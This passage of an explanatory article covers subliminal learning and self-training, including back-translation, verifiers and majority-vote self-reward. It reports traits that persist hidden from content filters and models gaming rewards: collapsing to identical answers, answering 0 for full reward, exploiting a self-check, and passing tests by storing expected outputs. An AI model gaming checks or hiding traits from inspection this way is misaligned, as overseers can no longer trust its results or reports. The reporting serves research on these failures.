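When they trained all the model's parameters instead of an add-on, the effect disappeared. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle. The conclusion about LoRA may be too broad, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which training method the service uses.

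Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives repeated training. They gave three copies of a model a preference for owls and passed it through ten generations, each a fresh copy trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average, so the loop gain was slightly below 1. They had picked two of the three starting models because more of their output would pass the filter, so a typical chain might retain less of the preference.

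### What a content filter misses

Vo and colleagues also found that a model can have a trait that doesn't show in its output. Without the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted towards that of the original owl-loving models. When the researchers added the internal change from a tenth-generation model to an untrained copy, the copy mentioned owls even without the system prompt. A developer who tested the models only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

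A filter that looks for forbidden words or opinions can't remove a signal carried by the choice of numbers. Ordinary sentences can also carry such a signal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* tested paraphrases that kept the original meaning and had passed aggressive content filtering, and found strong transmission of two of the five animal preferences tested. Its checks can't fully rule out slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases.

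Developers who reuse model-written text therefore need to know which model wrote it, and a watermark may help them find out. Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's should block the number signal in most cases. This may work less well for ordinary text, since Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which text carried a trait between different kinds of model. Testing the finished student under several system prompts would catch some traits that get through despite the filter and the choice of teacher.

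These experiments differ greatly from commercial training. Each teacher had one strong, harmless preference, and the students learned only from their teachers. A real training set mixes text from people and many models, which could dilute such a preference until it has no effect, or combine several similar ones. Vo and colleagues call this an open question.

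## When training on a model's own outputs improves it

Developers deliberately train models on their own outputs to make them better at translation, mathematics and programming. This practice, called self-training, uses examples that the model or an earlier version of it labelled or generated. Repeated training on its own text can also degrade a model, and one small language model ended up writing about jackrabbits with blue tails. Self-training produces lasting gains only if something besides the model's raw output enters the loop, such as a check on the answers, fresh data, a search for better answers or a true assumption about the task.

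### What unfiltered outputs can't add

Everything in a model's unfiltered outputs comes from the training data and chance, so they contain no new information about the world, as the regression example with accumulated data showed.

A model may still be able to produce good answers that it doesn't normally give. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describes a matrix. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. For 60.4% of the matrices, at least one of 50 candidate answers was that close. But the candidate the network rated most likely was within 1% only 19.2% of the time, so using the better answers required an outside check.

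### Assumptions that correct mistakes

Self-training dates back to at least 1965, when Scudder analysed pattern-recognition machines that learned from their own decisions. Thirty years later, Yarowsky used it in a program that worked out which meaning of an ambiguous word a writer intended. The program learned from unlabelled text, was right more than 96% of the time, and rivalled programs trained on hand-labelled examples.

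The word "plant" can mean a living thing or a factory. A program of this kind starts with a few clear cases, such as "plant life" and "manufacturing plant". It labels the other cases it is most sure about, retrains on them and repeats the process. Yarowsky built in the assumptions that a word tends to keep one meaning throughout a document and tends to have the same meaning next to the same neighbouring word. If a document contains "plant life" and later "plant species", the program can infer that "species" also indicates the living kind, and use that clue in other documents.

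The assumptions also let the program correct its own labels. If it labels each occurrence correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, and a document uses the word five times with one meaning, the majority label is right 84% of the time. In an article about a power plant and the trees around it, giving every occurrence the majority label would turn some correct labels into wrong ones. The method therefore depends on facts about language that were not in the program's own labels.

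### Back-translation

To learn to translate English into German, a system needs parallel text, but German text without a translation is far more plentiful. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, used that text through back-translation:

1. Train a German–English system on human translations.
2. Use it to translate German news articles into English.
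3. Pair each machine-made English sentence with its German original.
4. Train the English–German system on these pairs and the human ones together.

The machine-made text is the input, and the human text is the target the system learns to produce. The system reads some clumsy English, but all the German it learns to write from these pairs came from people. The team added 3.6 million back-translated pairs to 4.2 million human ones, and the score on 2015 news rose from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU. When they paired German text with a blank input instead, the score rose by only 0.4 points, so the machine-made English was useful despite its faults.

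They also tested how good the back-translations had to be. The final scores here are slightly higher because they come from four networks working together:

| System that made the English text | Its BLEU score | Final English–German BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 |
| Basic system, quick search | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| Basic system, wider search | 25.0 | 26.5 |
| System trained with back-translations | 28.3 | 26.6 |

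Making the English text with a system 6 points better improved the final result by only 0.6 points.

In forward translation, the machine-translated text is the target, as in Simard's experiments, so the system learns to reproduce the errors in it. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites a comparison in which forward translation helped much less than back-translation.

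If an online shop used Google Translate to turn its English pages into Hindi, training on those pages risked harming the English–Hindi system. The same pages could have improved the Hindi–English system, because they paired machine-translated Hindi input with human-written English, as back-translation does.

At Facebook, Edunov and colleagues applied back-translation to 226 million German sentences in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018). Their system scored 35.0 BLEU on a standard English–German test, while the commercial translator DeepL scored 33.3. To compare back-translations with human translations, they started with 640,000 human-translated pairs and added about 4.5 million more, using human translations in one version and machine-generated English in the other. Adding the machine-generated pairs produced 83% of the gain from adding the human ones on a news test, and 67%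 on a test of mixed text.

The method of generating the English also mattered. With 24 million back-translated sentences, beam search raised the average score from 31.0 to 31.8, while sampling raised it to 33.5. Sampling sometimes produced odd results, such as adding "Mr President" to a sentence about fairness, but it gave the system more varied English to learn from, which Edunov and colleagues think explains the gain. Beam search worked better when they had only 80,000 human pairs, probably because sampling from such a weak system produced too much nonsense.

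### How a verifier improves the data

Often the machine-made text has to be the target, as when a model learns from its own solutions to maths problems. Developers can then use a verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects outputs on grounds partly independent of the model. It can be a test, a proof checker or a person. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones:

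| | Before selection | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 540 |
| Wrong answers | 400 | 80 |
| Share right | 60% | 87% |

Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates affects the share:

new odds of a right answer = old odds × (acceptance rate for right answers ÷ acceptance rate for wrong ones)

Here the odds that an accepted answer is right rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.9/0.2 = 6.75, which means 87% of the accepted answers are right. A verifier that accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones has a ratio of 1, so it halves the amount of data and leaves the share of right answers at 60%.

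The effect of repeated rounds depends on which wrong answers get through. Suppose each new model is right as often as the answers it learned from. In one case, the verifier misses a random fifth of the wrong answers each time. In the other, a fifth of the original wrong answers contain a mistake that it never notices, and it catches all the rest:

| Round | Right answers, if the verifier misses mistakes at random | Right answers, if it always misses the same mistake |
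|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 97% | 86% |
| 3 | 99% | 85% |
| 10 | over 99% | 72% |

In the last column, the only mistake left after one round is the one the verifier doesn't detect. The verifier accepts every answer with that mistake but rejects a tenth of the right ones, so the mistake becomes more common. Its loop gain is above 1, although the verifier improved the data considerably at first.

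Feng and colleagues worked out how bad a model can be before selection fails. With two possible labels, a learner can follow the majority as long as accepted right answers outnumber accepted wrong ones. The model's error rate must therefore stay below:

φ/(φ + ψ)

φ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and ψ is the share of wrong ones. For the verifier with rates of 90% and 20%, the limit is 82%, so it could rescue a model that is wrong four times out of five. Without a verifier, the limit is 50%. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simple type of classifier, which goes from always right to always wrong as it crosses the limit. Real systems change more gradually.

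### Imperfect judges

In the eigenvalue task, Feng and colleagues trained new networks on up to 10 million of the first network's answers. Without a check on those answers, the new networks did worse than the original. When the team kept only correct answers, accuracy almost doubled. Even when the check accepted about half of the wrong answers, a new network could still beat the original.

The team then trained Llama-2 to summarise news, using an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. A model trained on the eighth of these generated summaries that were closest to the human ones beat a model trained on all the human summaries. Selecting the closest summaries required the human ones for comparison, however, so this method would not save anyone the work of writing them.

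A model that writes better summaries can be worse at selecting them for training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as choosing them at random. Training on the summaries that Llama-2 itself rated most likely produced a model better than the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from. Most of the articles were also new to Llama-2, so it had more than its old data to learn from.

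### Weak outside answers

A verifier can't help with questions that a model always gets wrong, because there is no right answer to accept. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, studied a procedure that brings in outside answers to these questions, even if most of them are wrong:

1. The model answers every question several times, and a check keeps the right answers.
2. Questions without a right answer go to an outside source, such as a person, who answers some fraction β of them correctly. Nobody checks these answers.
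3. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

Training on a correct outside answer gives the next model some chance of producing that answer. If it does, the answer passes the check and enters the training data again. Amin and colleagues proved that the error rate can approach zero for any β above zero. If one outside answer in ten is right, about 74 rounds are enough to reduce the error rate to 1%.

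The proof assumes that the model learns its training data perfectly and that the outside source remains just as successful even as the remaining questions get harder. Amin and colleagues accept that people would probably do worse on harder questions, but suggest that correcting a better model's drafts could help them keep up.

They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 7,000 school maths problems:

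| Training | Rounds | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.9% |
| Human-written solutions | 1 | 36.9% |
| The model's own solutions, unfiltered | 5 | 15.3% |
| Its correct solutions only | 5 | 37.1% |
| Its correct solutions and weak outside answers | 5 | 44.6% |

Training on its own outputs made the model much better when those outputs were filtered and worse when they were not. The "outside" answers came from the original Gemma model, which had many more attempts at the hard problems. The researchers kept its correct answers wherever there were any. The extra gain therefore came from more attempts and an answer key, without a separate teacher. When the researchers made half of the outside answers wrong, the model still scored 43.8%.

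### Games, proofs and programs

Go has a perfect verifier because its rules determine who has won. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations and usually found a better move than its network would have chosen immediately. The network learned to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner, so the next search started from a stronger network. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

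STaR, a method from 2022, applies a similar loop to written reasoning. According to Amin and colleagues, the model writes step-by-step solutions, and a filter removes those with wrong final answers. Developers train the original model on the rest and repeat the process. The filter also keeps solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of check as a reward. This approach has been central to the progress of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, as He, Zuo and colleagues explain in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). It works best where checking is much easier than solving. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that the proof-checking language Lean can verify in seconds. DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. Another system, Absolute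 Zero, trains on programming without human-written problems or solutions and checks its answers by running the code.

A model can even check its own work if the check is easy enough. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding that 3 × 7 + 5 makes 26 takes some trial and error, but confirming it takes very little effort. A small Qwen3 model that could already follow instructions solved just over 60% of the puzzles at first and more than 80% after training on its own judgments of its answers.

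In models that had not first been trained to follow instructions, the verdicts became less accurate after about 200 steps as the models began to exploit the check. Accuracy then recovered, and real performance kept rising. The smaller of these models improved with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction, so the result may not carry over easily to other tasks.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

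Answers to many questions are hard to check, so researchers have tried using majority voting among a model's own answers instead. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, answer each question 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one.

The vote is informative when right answers match and wrong ones vary. If the model is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always win. But if one wrong answer comes up half the time, the vote will usually reward it.

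At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's average score on three sets of competition problems. With two of the three training sets, it did as well as training on the true answers. With the largest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept improving the model. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Its answers all agreed, so it earned the highest possible reward.

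*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an even stranger example. A small Qwen model was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right formula for a physics problem but answered 0, and both answers received full reward.

These failures follow from the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority voting pushes a model towards the answer it already finds most likely, whether or not that answer is right. A reward for confidence had much the same effect when He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was right, and only made the model more certain of it.

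Even the early gains may not mean the model has learned new mathematics. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on them mostly rewarded wrong answers, but the model still improved on other competition problems. They mention earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format.

They also tested five types of self-reward and tuned each one. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and the most stable failed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding probable text produced very short answers, since every extra word lowers the total probability. The rewards for certainty about each word led to repetition. One run did not collapse, although He and colleagues call the collapse inevitable. It used a Qwen model with earlier training in reasoning, and its rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. The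 starting model matters, but a longer run might still have failed.

### Why more problems can make it worse

More training data can make learning from self-reward less stable, though it usually makes learning safer. When He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this by the parameters that all problems share. Training makes the model surer of its favourite answer to each problem, but it can also strengthen a general habit, such as answering 0. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training, so its own answer takes longer to become fixed. The general habit gets a push from every problem, so it grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. A larger set therefore gives the habit more time to take over while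 the separate answers are still uncertain. Collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds roughly:

ln(1/δ) ÷ (λ² × G)

δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the habit, λ is how strongly the habit affects each answer, and G is larger when the model is less sure at the start. Doubling λ cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter.

Ding tested the explanation on a small network similar to a language model. Removing the shared parameters' common effect on the answers prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula is less useful for forecasting. The version for networks ranked runs by risk, but it correctly predicted the outcome no more often than assuming that every run would collapse.

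Shafayat and colleagues broke the loop by having the original model vote once on every problem and using the results as fixed labels. Training then stayed stable and improved the model about as much as live voting did at its best. Another option is to stop training when performance peaks, a point they could find with true answers to 1% of the problems. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse considerably.

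### Passing the check without solving the problem

He and colleagues argue that outside checks stay reliable as models improve, because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become weaker. That is true of the software, but it may not check everything the developer wants. If a test runs a program on only three inputs, a program can pass by storing the three expected results. Training rewards this trick as much as a real solution, so the trick can spread like the unnoticed mistake in the selection example. Proof checkers are much harder to exploit, but they can't detect errors in translating the original problem into formal language.

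Selection can also make the training data less varied. If a model solves an easy problem nine times out of ten and a hard one once, keeping every correct solution gives it nine examples of the easy problem for each example of the hard one. Amin and colleagues' programming experiment shows the result after five rounds. These are the shares of the training problems that Gemma solved:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
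|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| Its correct solutions only | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Its correct solutions and weak outside answers | 69.0% | 84.0% |

Filtering made the model far more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but it didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve at all. The outside answers did increase that number, because they concentrated on the problems the model had failed. The two methods scored about the same on new programming problems, at 32.0% and 32.8%, compared with 27.4% before training. With only 374 training problems, the model probably saw too little variety to learn skills that carried over to new ones.

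### How long the gains last

A model can improve by learning to do reliably what it already does occasionally, but these gains run out when few such tasks remain. A developer can extend them by adding harder problems, more search or new answers from outside the model. When a model learns Go by playing against itself, the problems get harder automatically because its opponent improves along with it. The rules still determine the winner of every game correctly, so the loop can continue for millions of games.

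Back-translation has no such supply of harder problems. Sennrich and colleagues repeated the process using a German–English system that was itself trained on back-translations, and the English–German score rose by only 0.1 BLEU over the previous round. The first round's gain remains because the targets are still German written by people, but further improvement needs more German text.

The evidence on language models that learn from checked answers covers much shorter periods. Amin and colleagues stopped after five rounds, and Shafayat and colleagues followed single training runs, so neither experiment lasted long enough to show when the gains end.
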